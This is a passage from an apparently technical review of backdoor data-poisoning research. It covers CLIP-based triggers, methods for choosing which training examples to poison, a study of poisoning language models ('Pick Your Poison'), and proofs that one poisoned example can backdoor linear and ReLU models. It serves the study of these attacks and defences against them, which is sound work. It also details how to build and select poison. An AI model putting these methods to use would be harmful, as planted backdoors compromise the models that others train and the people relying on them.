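Whether the CLIP triggers are harder to see depends on the measure. Li, Sun and colleagues computed two scores for 500 images from ImageNet-50. On peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when the pixel changes are smaller on average, the CLIP triggers scored about 33 in the number-constrained attack, compared with 32 for the patch and 22 for the blended photograph. On structural similarity, where 1 means identical, they scored 0.72 and 0.71, below both the patch (0.995) and the blended photograph (0.79). The patch changes only four pixels of a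 large picture, while a CLIP perturbation changes the whole picture. The researchers thought their images looked more natural than the others, but this was their own judgement.

Two further tests on CIFAR-100 combined these constraints, since real attackers may face several at once. In one, the 500 poisoned images came from a single wrong class and half were from outside the dataset. In the other, they came from three classes and three quarters were from outside. The CLIP methods kept their advantage in both. They also worked with different versions of CLIP and against a small transformer trained on CIFAR-10.

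### Flowers and satellite images

CLIP was trained mostly on ordinary web images, so it may be less useful to an attacker whose victim uses more specialised images. The researchers tried two datasets of such images.

Oxford-Flowers contains 8,189 photographs of 102 kinds of flower common in Britain. It is a fine-grained dataset, meaning its classes look much alike. The victim trained on 6,140 of the photographs, and the attacker poisoned 307 of these, or 5 percent. In this number-constrained attack, the CLIP triggers again did better than the patch and the blended photograph, and erasing helped across the triggers. The test shows that the method works when classes differ only subtly, but flower photographs are common on the web.

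Aerial photographs are a harder test. The UCM dataset has 100 pictures in each of 21 categories, such as harbors, runways and golf courses. The victim trained a VGG-16 on half of them, and the target class was "agricultural". A poisoning rate of 5 percent meant about 52 poisoned pictures. The researchers compared the standard CLIP with a version that others had fine-tuned on satellite images. In the class-constrained attack, the poisoned pictures all came from one class other than the target. The table gives attack success rates with pixel changes of up to 8 out of 255.

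| Trigger | Erasing | Number-constrained, CLIP | Number-constrained, satellite version | Class-constrained, CLIP | Class-constrained, satellite version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | no | 91.6% | 91.6% | 69.2% | 69.2% |
| Patch | yes | 92.1% | 95.2% | 66.1% | 83.7% |
| Blended photograph | no | 79.8% | 79.8% | 32.9% | 32.9% |
| Blended photograph | yes | 80.5% | 90.4% | 33.8% | 52.6% |
| Universal perturbation | no | 86.0% | 91.7% | 72.2% | 82.3% |
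| Universal perturbation | yes | 96.2% | 99.0% | 71.9% | 86.5% |
| Contrastive trigger | no | 89.8% | 93.7% | 58.5% | 73.5% |
| Contrastive trigger | yes | 96.1% | 98.9% | 71.7% | 83.3% |

The patch and the blended photograph do not use CLIP, so without erasing their results are the same for both versions.

With the standard CLIP and no erasing, the plain patch beat both CLIP triggers in the number-constrained attack. In the class-constrained attack, the patch beat the contrastive trigger by almost 11 points. Erasing put the CLIP triggers ahead but slightly weakened the patch in the class-constrained attack.

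The satellite version helped much more. In the class-constrained attack, it raised the success rate of the patch with erasing from 66.1 to 83.7 percent, slightly above the contrastive trigger. So a public model suited to the victim's images mattered more here than the choice between a patch and an optimised trigger. The standard CLIP did better with pixel changes of 16, but in the class-constrained attack it still fell short of the satellite version at 8.

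The table also isolates the effect of narrow data from that of a low poisoning rate, because the rate was 5 percent throughout. Drawing the poisoned pictures from one class instead of all of them lowered the patch's score by 22 points and the blended photograph's by 47.

The paper suggests using MedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images, in attacks on medical data, but does not report testing it. In fields with no such public model, the results with standard CLIP are probably a better indication of how well an attack would work.

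### Whether earlier attacks assumed full access

Li, Sun and colleagues present their setting as a correction to earlier work, stating in the preprint's introduction that all previous backdoor attacks assumed full access to the data.

That claim is too broad. In 2017, Chen and colleagues imagined an insider who saw none of the company's other training photographs and could add only a few. Li, Sun and colleagues cite that work and take their blended trigger from it. They also say they chose the patch and the blended photograph as baselines because neither depends on the victim's training data. The abstract of *Narcissus* had also noted that access to a complete dataset is often difficult or unfeasible.

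The paper's appendix makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend, which is that many of the more advanced attacks, including Sleeper Agent and the hidden trigger attack, need a substitute model trained on the entire training set. This is true of the attacks as their inventors tested them, and it explains why an attacker with partial data can't simply use the strongest published method.

The paper's own contribution was to distinguish kinds of partial access and test each separately. Chen and colleagues had not examined attacks in which all the poisoned images come from one class or from another source. But the paper's only baselines were the patch and the blended photograph, so its experiments don't show whether CLIP gives a single-class attacker any advantage over Narcissus.

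Later papers have continued to reduce what the attacker needs. Nguyen and colleagues assume an attacker who supplies training data, has examples only from the target class, and knows nothing about the model, the training or other suppliers' data. To their knowledge, this is the most constrained threat of its kind. The 2017 insider had access to even less data but could attach false labels, so which attacker is weaker depends on whether access to data or control over labels matters more.

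ShadowPrint, an attack from *Poison in the Well* (2025), targets the features inside a network and is meant to rely less on access to training data. It reached success rates of up to 100 percent at poisoning rates between 0.01 and 0.05 percent, or 5 to 25 images in a dataset the size of CIFAR-10. Li, Sun and colleagues used at least 453 images in tests on their three main datasets.

### How federated learning differs

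Federated learning also uses data from many sources, but the participants train the model together. For example, several hospitals might each train a copy of a network on their own scans and send the weights, but not the scans, to a server that combines them.

A dishonest hospital has more power than a dishonest data supplier. As Li, Sun and colleagues point out, it controls its local data and training, including the learning rate and the number of passes. It can also alter the weights before sending them and change its approach from one round to the next. If the server takes a simple average of ten hospitals' changes, an attacker could multiply its own change by ten to cancel out the averaging. A supplier who only sends pictures has one chance to influence the model and no control over how the victim uses them.

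An attacker in federated learning is often data-constrained but not black-box, since each participant receives the shared model and helps train it. Li, Sun and colleagues found that backdoor research in this area had mostly considered participants with fewer examples and had not thoroughly explored those with only some classes or a different kind of data.

In vertical federated learning, the participants hold different information about the same people. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance company that works with a maker of wearable devices and a healthcare center. For each applicant, the two partners run their own data through local networks and send the insurer the resulting lists of numbers, called embeddings. The insurer joins the lists and uses another network to predict the applicant's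 risk. During training, it sends each partner the gradients needed to improve its local network.

A dishonest device maker could plant a backdoor by altering its embeddings during training and later add the trigger to get an unsuitable applicant approved. The device maker takes part in every prediction, so it doesn't need a separate way to deliver the trigger. But it has only some of the features of each example and none of the labels, and the insurer doesn't have to tell it what the classes mean or how many there are.

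Zhao and colleagues argue that earlier attacks assumed knowledge such a partner would not have. Every attack they reviewed requires the attacker to identify or infer some training examples of the target class, and some also need all the class labels or the final network's output. They conclude that "no existing attacks remain feasible" under a threat model that rules out all knowledge of the task. By this standard, even the attackers in Li, Sun and colleagues' paper know a lot, because they know the class names and can label their own poisoned images.

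Zhao and colleagues also ran nine existing attacks under common settings on more realistic data. On KUHAR, a dataset of sensor recordings of human activities, six succeeded less than 8 percent of the time. The strongest attack succeeded 72 percent of the time there and at least 82 percent on the other five datasets, but it needs several labelled examples of the target class. On satellite images, it always succeeded but reduced the model's ordinary accuracy from 67 to 57 percent.

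## Choosing which examples to poison

Most of the attacks so far add the trigger to images picked at random. Sleeper Agent instead chooses target-class images by their gradients, which nearly doubled its success rate. Choosing images carefully can strengthen an attack without poisoning more of them, but many selection methods require the attacker to see the whole training set.

### Why some examples work better

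In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2022) counted "forgetting events", in which a network gives a poisoned image the target label at one step of training and a different label at the next. In a test on CIFAR-10 with a blended photograph as the trigger, the network never forgot 66 percent of the poisoned images, forgot 17 percent once, and forgot another 17 percent at least twice.

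The researchers then removed poisoned images, starting with the ones the network forgot least. The attack barely weakened until about 40 percent of them were gone, whereas removing images at random weakened it from the start. A likely reason is that an image the network learns quickly soon produces almost no error, so it stops influencing the weights.

One selection method starts with a random set of images to poison. The attacker trains a backdoored network from scratch, discards the half of the set with the fewest forgetting events, replaces it with new random images and repeats this ten times. On CIFAR-10, the final set matched the success of random selection with 14 to 59 percent fewer poisoned images, even when the victim used a different architecture or training settings.

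When the target class was "truck", the method mostly picked automobiles. But randomly chosen images with the same class proportions did no better than random images spread evenly across classes, so the benefit came from which individual images the method picked.

The method requires the whole training set and ten rounds of training. The attacker also has to guess how the victim will train, since the forgetting events come from a trial attack.

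### Selecting without a trial attack

Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), some of whom also studied data constraints, found in *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency* that selecting examples by forgetting events usually lost some of its advantage when the victim's training differed from the trial attack. They proposed a faster method that doesn't need a trial attack.

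The attacker adds the trigger to each image $x_i$ to get $x_i'$, then passes both versions through a feature extractor $E$, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers. The score is the cosine similarity between the two lists:

$$s_i=\cos\big(E(x_i),\,E(x_i')\big)$$

A high score means that the trigger hardly changes the features. If an image of a frog with the trigger still has the features of a frog, the victim's network can learn the label "airplane" only by relying on the trigger.

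Poisoning the 500 CIFAR-10 images with the highest similarity scores worked better than poisoning the 500 with the lowest, but worse than random selection. The researchers blame a lack of variety among the top images, so their method picks 500 at random from the 5,000 highest-scoring images.

The standard version uses an extractor trained on a clean copy of the victim's dataset, so it needs a clean substitute model but not a backdoored one. A public extractor trained on ImageNet also beat random selection, and it requires no training by the attacker. Scoring CIFAR-10 took 17 seconds with a ready-made extractor and 562 seconds when the time to train the extractor was included, compared with 9,150 seconds for selection by forgetting events.

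With 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18 victim, the method raised the success rate from 93.3 to 98.0 percent for a patch and from 85.5 to 93.1 percent for a blended photograph. It beat random selection in all 72 combinations of trigger, architecture and image alterations that Li and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10, and selection by forgetting events in 63 of them. Selection by forgetting events tended to do better with the blended trigger when the victim used VGG-16, the same architecture as the trial attack.

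### Covering the whole dataset

Scoring images one at a time can waste a small budget, because the network may learn much the same thing from two high-scoring images. Yang and colleagues' method, published in August 2026, instead spreads the poisoned images across the dataset. Its black-box attacker can read the whole clean training set and relabel the chosen images. The attacker extracts features with DINOv3, a public encoder, without training it further.

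The number of images to poison is

$$B=\lfloor rN\rfloor$$

where $r$ is the poisoning rate, $N$ is the number of training images and the brackets mean rounding down. For CIFAR-10 at a rate of 0.04 percent, this gives 0.0004 × 50,000 = 20 images. Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, has 9,469 training images, so a rate of 0.25 percent gives 23.67, which rounds down to 23.

The attacker sets aside the target class, computes the features of every other image and scales each list of features to length 1. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts the images into $B$ groups. It assigns each image to the nearest of $B$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its group and repeats. From each group $C_b$, with centre $\mu_b$, the attacker poisons the image whose features $h_i$ are closest to the centre:

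$$j_b=\arg\min_{i\in C_b}\lVert h_i-\mu_b\rVert^2$$

With 20 groups and 45,000 candidates, each poisoned image stands for 2,250 images on average.

The image nearest the centre also has the smallest total squared distance to the rest of its group. Suppose a group has three images, each with a single feature, and the feature values are 1, 2 and 6. The centre is 3, so the attacker picks the image at 2. Its squared distances to the three images add up to 1 + 0 + 16 = 17, compared with 26 for the image at 1 and 41 for the image at 6.

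Yang and colleagues support the rule with a bound. They compare the average effect of poisoning every candidate, $\Delta_{\mathcal C}$, with the average effect of poisoning only the selected set, $\Delta_{\mathcal S}$, where "effect" means the change in the model's preference for the target class after a small training step:

$$\lvert\Delta_{\mathcal C}-\Delta_{\mathcal S}\rvert\ \le\ \eta L\sqrt{\Delta_2}+\eta M\,\Gamma$$

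Here $\Delta_2$ is the average squared distance from a candidate to the nearest selected image, and $\Gamma$ measures how unevenly the candidates are divided among the selected images. If one of two selected images represents 90 percent of the candidates and the other 10 percent, $\Gamma$ is |0.9 − 0.5| + |0.1 − 0.5| = 0.8. The constant $L$ limits how sharply the effect varies between images, the constant $M$ limits how large the effect can be, and $\eta$ sets the step size.

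The bound explains why poisoning a well-spread set should have a similar effect to poisoning every candidate, but it applies only to a small step from fixed weights. It also doesn't show that matching the average candidate is the best strategy, so the support for the method comes mainly from the experiments.

The table gives average success rates over five runs against a ResNet-18.

| Dataset | Trigger | Poisoned images | Random | Forgetting events | Proxy-free | Feature coverage |
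|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 20 | 81.2% | 86.1% | 85.7% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 20 | 87.3% | 88.4% | 93.7% | 96.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Patch | 150 | 83.8% | 86.0% | 83.4% | 93.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Blended | 100 | 93.3% | 93.8% | 93.9% | 98.2% |
| Imagenette | Patch | 23 | 68.3% | 78.7% | 83.4% | 96.1% |
| Imagenette | Blended | 94 | 86.3% | 92.6% | 89.5% | 95.0% |

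On CIFAR-10, the gain over random selection was 17 points with the patch and 9 with the blended trigger. Choosing the images took 21 seconds. Feature coverage also beat three other selection methods in every row. In this comparison, the proxy-free method used the same public encoder instead of one trained on the victim's data, which may have weakened it.

Part of the gain with the CIFAR-10 patch seems to come from the mix of classes. Random images with the same number from each class as the feature-coverage set did about 6 points better than ordinary random selection, but 11 points worse than the feature-coverage set itself. This differs from the result of Xia and colleagues, who used larger poisoned sets, in which a random choice may already give a good mix. Taking a random image from each group, instead of the one nearest the centre, did about 7 points worse.

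Another algorithm, k-center, spreads the selected images as widely as possible by minimising the largest distance from any candidate to its nearest selected image. Unusual images can therefore make up much of the selection, and the algorithm's success rate was only about 51 percent.

The same 20 images worked about 90 percent of the time on a small transformer and 86 to 92 percent of the time when the victim trained with Adam, a common optimisation method. Replacing DINOv3 with any of four other public encoders kept the success rate above 95 percent. The attacker therefore needs little knowledge of the victim's model, but in all these tests the attacker had the full set of candidates and could attach false labels.

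### Choosing within one class

In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen and colleagues assume a black-box attacker who supplies all the training images of the target class, with correct labels, and sees none of the victim's images from other classes. One version of the method uses a public pretrained model, and the other uses unrelated public images.

Both versions look for target-class images that are hard to learn, such as an airplane that looks unlike the others, because the trigger then becomes a useful shortcut for the model. Nguyen and colleagues first tested this with a model trained on every class and found that the attack succeeded more often when they poisoned harder images. Their attacker cannot train such a model, so it has to estimate difficulty another way.

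In the version without extra images, the attacker measures how far each image is from its neighbours within the class. For features $z_i$ and $z_j$ from the pretrained model, the distance and the score are

$$d(x_i,x_j)=1-\frac{z_i\cdot z_j}{\lVert z_i\rVert\,\lVert z_j\rVert},\qquad s(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}d(x,x_i)$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_k$ are the $k$ nearest images in the target class. With three neighbours at cosine similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the score is 0.2. The main tests used 50 neighbours, and the attacker poisons the images with the highest scores. These scores had a correlation of 0.50 with a measure of difficulty from a model that had seen every class, so they are a rough guide.

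In the other version, the attacker trains a substitute model to tell the target class apart from Tiny-ImageNet pictures, then poisons the target-class images on which that model has the highest loss.

The following success rates are for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with 500 of the 5,000 airplane pictures poisoned. The self-supervised model learned its features without labels, and the supervised model learned to classify ImageNet.

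| Trigger | Random | Neighbours, self-supervised model | Neighbours, supervised model | Substitute with public images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 45.0% | 91.7% | 92.1% | 81.3% |
| Blended | 37.6% | 52.9% | 60.9% | 56.9% |
| Wave | 60.5% | 80.6% | 85.4% | 80.8% |

Selection more than doubled the patch's success rate. The blended trigger remained fairly weak, and the patch still failed on traffic signs, where selection with the self-supervised model raised its success rate only from 6 to 11 percent. Another test was closer to the case of a dishonest user who submits their own photographs. The attacker poisoned half the pictures of one celebrity with the wave trigger, and selection raised the success rate from 29 to 62 percent.

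CLIP worked less well here than the other pretrained models. Its image features gave 76 percent with the patch and 65 percent with the wave. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that training CLIP to match pictures with captions makes it ignore small visual details.

Unusual images help this attacker, yet k-center did badly in the tests by Yang and colleagues. The labels probably explain the difference. A frog labelled "airplane" conflicts with its label, so even an ordinary frog makes the network rely on the trigger, and ordinary frogs are most like the images the attacker will use later. A correctly labelled airplane makes the network rely on the trigger only if it is hard to recognise. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) applies the same idea to text by choosing passages that a substitute model rates as least likely to belong to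 their true class.

### Reading everything but changing little

Some attackers can study a public dataset but change only the part they contributed. He, Xing and colleagues (2023) tested such a limit in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*. They designed their method to make poisoned images harder to detect, even if the backdoor becomes slightly less reliable.

The attacker trains a substitute on the clean training set and picks images for which it gives similar probabilities to the true class and the target class:

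$$\lvert p_{\text{true}}(x)-p_{\text{target}}(x)\rvert\le\varepsilon$$

If the substitute model assigns a truck image a 45 percent probability of being a truck and a 40 percent probability of being an airplane, the difference is 0.05, so the image qualifies if $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. Such images lie near the boundary between the two classes. After poisoning, they should stand out less among real airplanes than a typical truck would.

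In the restricted test, the attacker could poison images only from a subset containing 10, 5 or 1 percent of CIFAR-10. The attacker added a patch to a tenth of that subset, which gave 500, 250 or 50 poisoned images.

| Subset the attacker can change | Random | Forgetting events | Confidence-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 93.7% |
| 5% | 98.4% | 99.7% | 92.9% |
| 1% | 97.2% | 99.7% | 92.3% |

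These figures are for a victim with no defence. The confidence-driven choice was the least successful of the three, but it did better when He and colleagues added a defence. Against a defence that removes images with unusual features, it succeeded 8.5 percent of the time with the smallest subset, compared with 0.6 percent for random selection.

The test shows that access to a small share of the dataset can be enough to plant a backdoor, but it is weaker evidence of how well the attack works when the attacker sees only that share. The method's substitute model learns from the full clean training set, and the paper doesn't mention training it on less data for this test. The attacker therefore seems able to see the whole dataset but change only part of it. The number of poisoned images also shrank with the subset, so the small drop in success may have nothing to do with having fewer images to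 choose from.

### What a fragment costs

Comparing results across papers cannot show how much an attacker loses by seeing only part of the data. He et al. and Li et al. each poisoned 500 random CIFAR-10 images with a patch and false labels to attack a ResNet-18, but one paper reported a success rate of 99.9 percent and the other 93.3 percent. This gap is larger than the gain from the proxy-free method with the same trigger, so differences in training or in the patch can matter more than the selection rule. *Wicked Oddities* also poisoned 500 images in its patch experiment but kept the correct labels, which explains much of its low baseline.

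*Wicked Oddities* offers a better comparison. It tests an earlier method by Gao and colleagues, which trains a model on all ten classes and poisons the target-class images with the highest loss. With 500 poisoned images, it reached 87.6 percent with the patch, 58.2 percent with the blended trigger and 80.8 percent with the wave. The one-class attacker with the self-supervised model did 4 points better with the patch, 5 points worse with the blended trigger and about as well with the wave.

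In the paper's comparison, the one-class attacker looks stronger with the blended trigger, at 66.5 percent, but that figure appears to be a mistake because it matches the paper's result for 1,000 poisoned images, not 500. Even with the lower figure for 500, seeing the other nine classes gave no consistent advantage. A good pretrained model seems to provide most of the information the attacker would otherwise get from those classes about which airplanes are unusual.

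Nguyen and colleagues also reduced the attacker's share of the target class, using the wave trigger and poisoning 5 percent of the class.

| Share of the target class visible | Random | Selected | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50.3% | 76.4% | 26.1 points |
| 50% | 43.4% | 70.7% | 27.3 points |
| 20% | 45.3% | 68.9% | 23.7 points |

When the attacker could see only a fifth of the class, the success of selected images fell by about 7 points. Some loss is expected, because if the number of poisoned images stayed at 250, the attacker was picking the oddest 25 percent of 1,000 images instead of the oddest 5 percent of 5,000. But random selection should work equally well on the full class and on a random fifth of it, and its results also varied by 7 points, so the true loss could be smaller or larger than the measured one.

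None of these tests measures how much less effective feature coverage would be if the attacker had only some of the training data. A supplier with a random 2,500 CIFAR-10 images would still have about 2,250 outside the target class, enough to form 20 varied groups, so the loss might be modest. A supplier with only frog images could cover the different kinds of frog, but would have no images of the trucks or ships that the trigger must also work on.

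In experiments on language models, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, fixed the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples. Success rates ranged from 3 to 80 percent depending only on which examples they chose. Examples also interacted. In one test, the best set of four succeeded 76 percent of the time, but four copies of the best single example never worked.

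One method fine-tunes the model on each of several hundred poisoned sets, measures the results, and trains a second model to predict which other sets will work. On a small language model, enlarging the pool of candidate examples from 900 to 50,000 raised the attack's success rate from 60 to 68 percent. The success rate of an alternative that scored examples individually fell from 36 to 16 percent, so the larger pool helped only the method that evaluated whole sets.

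The trial runs use the victim's model and clean data, so this attacker is neither black-box nor data-constrained. Muhamed and colleagues also tested whether sets of examples chosen for one model worked on nine others. The chosen sets beat the best of ten random sets on six of the nine models for two of the backdoors, but on only four for the third.

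## Proofs that one poisoned example can be enough

Yang and colleagues needed only 20 well-chosen images to backdoor a CIFAR-10 model. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove that an attacker who never sees the training data can backdoor some simple models with one poisoned example. The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds up the results.

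### Earlier proofs

*The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) showed that one example can force a linear model to take any weights the attacker wants, provided the attacker knows all the other training data. Training converges where the gradients of all the examples add up to zero, so the attacker computes the total gradient of the other examples at the desired weights and adds an example whose gradient cancels it.

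Suppose the attacker wants the model to have weights (1, 1), where the gradients of the honest examples add up to (30, −40). The attacker adds an example with features (−30, 40) and label 9. A model with the desired weights would predict 10, an error of 1, so the example's gradient under squared-error loss is (−30, 40). The total gradient is now zero, so training settles on the attacker's weights. But the attacker can't compute the total without every honest example, and the added example may have to be very large. Hoang notes that limiting the allowed inputs, for instance to pixel values between 0 and 255, prevents this attack.

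*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) gives guarantees that don't depend on knowing individual examples. However, its upper bound on the model's error on triggered inputs includes the model's error on the poisoned data divided by the poisoning rate. If one example in 2,000 is poisoned and the average error on the poisoned data is 0.001, the bound is at least 2, which is useless because the error can't exceed 1. The paper leaves open when an attack can succeed if the poisoning rate shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows.

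They found that if each class follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, the most effective trigger of a given size moves inputs in the direction in which clean data vary least. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for regularised linear models with many features.

### A spam filter with two features

Suppose a spam filter describes each message with two numbers. The first is 2 for legitimate mail, labelled +1, and −2 for spam, labelled −1. The second is zero in every clean message. The filter accepts a message $x$ if its score $w\cdot x$ is at least zero, and training chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

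$$\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2+C\sum_{(x,y)}\max\big(0,\,1-y\,w\cdot x\big)$$

The first term keeps the weights small. The second, called the hinge loss, penalises every example that doesn't score at least 1 on the correct side of zero. The constant $C$ sets the balance between them. With one message of each kind and $C=1$, training produces the weights (0.5, 0), so legitimate mail scores 1 and spam scores −1.

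The attacker now adds one message with features (0, 4) and the label +1. The second weight has no effect on the scores of clean messages, so training can raise it until the poisoned message scores 1. The weights become (0.5, 0.25). If the attacker then adds 8 to the second feature of a spam message, its score rises from −1 to 1 and the filter accepts it.

The poisoned message must be far enough from zero. If it were at (0, 0.5), the penalty on large weights would keep the second weight from growing past 0.5, and the message would score only 0.25.

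Real data usually vary at least slightly in every direction, so clean examples can pull against the poisoned one. If 1,000 clean messages each pulled the second weight against the attacker's aim with a strength of up to 0.05, their combined pull could reach 50. The attacker could overcome it by placing the poisoned message slightly more than 50 units out.

### The theorem for linear classifiers

An attacker who can't see the data doesn't know the direction in which it varies least, so Peinemann and colleagues choose a direction at random. When inputs have many features, a random direction is nearly at right angles to most examples, so those examples have only a small component along it.

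The theorem assumes that the victim trains a linear classifier with the loss above on $n$ clean examples. No clean example is longer than $R$, where length means the square root of the sum of the squared features, and the classifier's scores on clean inputs stay between $-B$ and $B$. The attacker draws a direction independently of the data. Let $\tau$ be a number chosen so that, with high probability, the cosine of the angle between this direction and every training example lies between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. The attacker adds one example $x_p$ in the random direction, with the label +1 and a length $r$ that satisfies

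$$r>\frac12\left(n\tau R+\sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2+\frac4C}\right)$$

Then, with high probability, the trained classifier gives the label +1 to every clean input $x$ once the attacker changes it to $x+Bx_p$.

The proof assumes the opposite of what the attacker wants, namely that the best classifier gives the poisoned example a score below 1. The hinge loss would then still penalise this example, so it would pull the weights towards itself with a strength proportional to $r$. The clean examples and the penalty on large weights can resist only up to a limit. The gradient's component along the poisoned example, multiplied by $r$, would be less than

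$$1+Cn\tau Rr-Cr^2$$

When $r$ is large enough, this is negative. The gradient is then nonzero, so training could still improve the classifier, which contradicts the assumption that it was the best one. The poisoned example must therefore score at least 1. Adding it $B$ times to a clean input raises that input's score by at least $B$, so even an input that scored $-B$ now scores at least zero.

If the clean data have no component in the chosen direction, $\tau$ can be zero and the required length is $1/\sqrt C$, which is 1 in the spam example.

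### Linear regression

A linear regressor predicts a number, so pushing the output past a threshold isn't enough. The attacker wants the model to predict exactly $B$, the top of its range, which is also the poisoned example's label. They must add the right multiple of $x_p$ to each input:

$$\alpha=\frac{B-f(x)}{f(x_p)}$$

If the poisoned model predicts 0.2 for an input and 0.8 for the poisoned example, and the attacker wants a prediction of 1, then $\alpha$ is (1 − 0.2)/0.8 = 1. Both predictions come from the poisoned model, so this version of the theorem requires querying it after training.

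### The effect on ordinary predictions

Peinemann and colleagues adapt a result by Wang and colleagues to limit the harm to clean predictions:

$$r^{\text{clean}}(f_{\text{poi}})\ \le\ \frac{1}{1-1/n}\;r^{\text{poi}}(f_{\text{poi}})$$

The left side is the poisoned model's expected error on clean data, measured against the best possible predictor. The right side contains the model's expected error on a mixture in which $1/n$ of the data is poisoned. With 2,000 examples, the factor in front is about 1.0005.

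This guarantee is limited because the mixture is almost entirely clean, so a model that does badly on clean data will also do badly on the mixture. The inequality also doesn't show that either error is small, or compare the poisoned model with one trained only on clean data.

A separate theorem gives a much stronger guarantee under the stricter condition that every clean input has a component of exactly zero along the poisoned example. The best linear model trained with that example then makes the same predictions on clean inputs as the best one trained without it. This is because the weights and the training objective both split into a part along the poisoned direction and a part at right angles to it. As in the spam filter, the poisoned example determines the first part of the weights and the clean data determine the second.

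Some real data has such unused directions. For example, the corner pixels that Gu and colleagues used for their MNIST triggers are always dark in the original images. But an attacker has to know about an unused direction to exploit it, and a random direction will rarely be one. The guarantee of no harm therefore doesn't generally apply to the attacker who knows only the aggregate facts.

### Extending the proof to ReLU networks

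A ReLU network passes the input through several layers of weights and replaces negative values with zero after each hidden layer. The proof has to track what happens to the angles between the poisoned example and the clean ones along the way. It treats each layer as random starting weights plus a small change from training, and uses an earlier result about very wide random layers. If two inputs meet at an angle $\theta$, the cosine of the angle between their outputs is approximately

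$$\cos\theta+\frac{\sin\theta-\theta\cos\theta}{\pi}$$

The cosine between two inputs at right angles rises from 0 to about 0.32 after one layer and 0.49 after two, because replacing negative values with zero makes the outputs more alike. Deeper layers therefore lose much of the separation that a random direction provides.

The attacker can compensate with a longer example. Under the theorem's conditions, the network's prediction for the poisoned example keeps rising during training as long as it is below the desired level $1-\varphi$ and

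$$(1-\varphi)(ar-b)^2-cr-d>0$$

with $ar>b$. Here $a$ and $b$ describe how the layers change the example's length, while $c$ and $d$ limit the opposing pull of the clean data and grow with $n$. The squared term eventually exceeds the others as $r$ increases.

The result covers fully connected networks without bias terms, the constants that many networks add at each layer. The layers must be very wide, and the weights must stay close to their starting values. The attacker also needs a local Lipschitz bound, a limit on how fast the network's output can change near the poisoned example.

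### The experiments

Peinemann and colleagues tested the attack on seven datasets, adding a single poisoned example each time. They trained linear models on four tables of measurements and ReLU networks on the other three. In all the classification tests, the poisoned model gave the attacker's label to every triggered test input. Accuracy on inputs without the trigger fell modestly in some cases.

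For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained a network with five hidden layers to separate vehicles from animals. They poisoned one of 50,000 examples, or 0.002 percent, a fifth of the rate Feng and colleagues used for Eminence. However, the task was easier, with two classes instead of ten, and the attacker added a trigger about four times as long as the longest clean image. A change that large would probably push many pixels outside the range an image file allows.

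An earlier version of the paper gives exact figures for the linear models. On Spambase, an email dataset, poisoning lowered benign accuracy from 82.9 to 81.8 percent and raised the attack success rate from 18 to 100 percent. On a phishing website dataset, accuracy fell from 92.5 to 92.4 percent, and the success rate rose from almost zero to 100 percent. But the researchers had analysed each dataset to find the direction of least variation, which the attacker in the theorem could not do. The revised version uses random directions.

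The 18 percent on Spambase is the average for unpoisoned models over five runs, with a standard deviation of 37 points. Those figures are consistent with a trigger that fooled the unpoisoned model on about 92 percent of emails in one run and none in the other four. A large trigger can sometimes change a linear model's prediction without any poisoning.

In the regression tests, the attack became less accurate when the attacker could query the model at most once. An attacker who couldn't query it at all had to use the test inputs' true labels as estimates of the model's predictions. This worked better when the model was accurate and the poisoned example was long.

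The researchers also checked the theorem about identical predictions by adding a feature to the data that was zero in every clean example. For 100 random test inputs, the linear models trained with and without the poisoned example gave the same predictions to two decimal places.

### What the attacker still needs to know

The theorems assume an attacker who reads none of the training examples and adds only one, but can choose its features and label freely. The attacker still needs some information about the model and how it is trained.

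| Proof | Victim's model | Training procedure | What the attacker knows about the data | Data the attacker writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoang, one example | known | known | every example | one example of any size |
| Wang and colleagues | not needed | not needed | the direction of least variation, for the best trigger | a fixed share |
| Peinemann and colleagues | architecture and output range $B$ | learning algorithm and constant $C$ | number of examples $n$ and maximum length $R$ | one example of any size |

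The attack is therefore data-constrained but not black-box. For a linear classifier, however, the attacker doesn't need exact numbers. If the attacker overestimates $n$, $R$ or $B$, or underestimates $C$, the guarantee still holds, but the poisoned example or the trigger is larger than necessary.

A larger poisoned example doesn't always strengthen a trigger of fixed size. In the spam filter, the second weight is greatest when the poisoned message is at a distance of 1 and shrinks as the message moves further out. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* similarly proves that the model's alignment with the trigger peaks at a finite trigger strength. The attack by Peinemann and colleagues avoids the problem because its trigger grows with the poisoned example.

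### The size of the poisoned example

The theorem needs only one poisoned example because it allows that example to be enormous. The example's length must always exceed $n\tau R$. Spambase has about 2,000 training emails with 57 features each, and a 95 percent chance of success requires a $\tau$ of about 0.52, so the poisoned example would have to be over 1,000 times as long as the longest clean email. Doubling the number of emails would slightly more than double this length.

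The poisoned examples in the experiments were much shorter than the theorem calls for. On Spambase, CIFAR-10 and Parkinsons (a set of voice measurements), they were no longer than the longest clean example. The theorem allows for the worst case, in which every clean example counteracts the poisoned one as strongly as it can. In practice, many of the clean examples' effects probably cancel each other out, and those that already score beyond 1 on the correct side have no effect.

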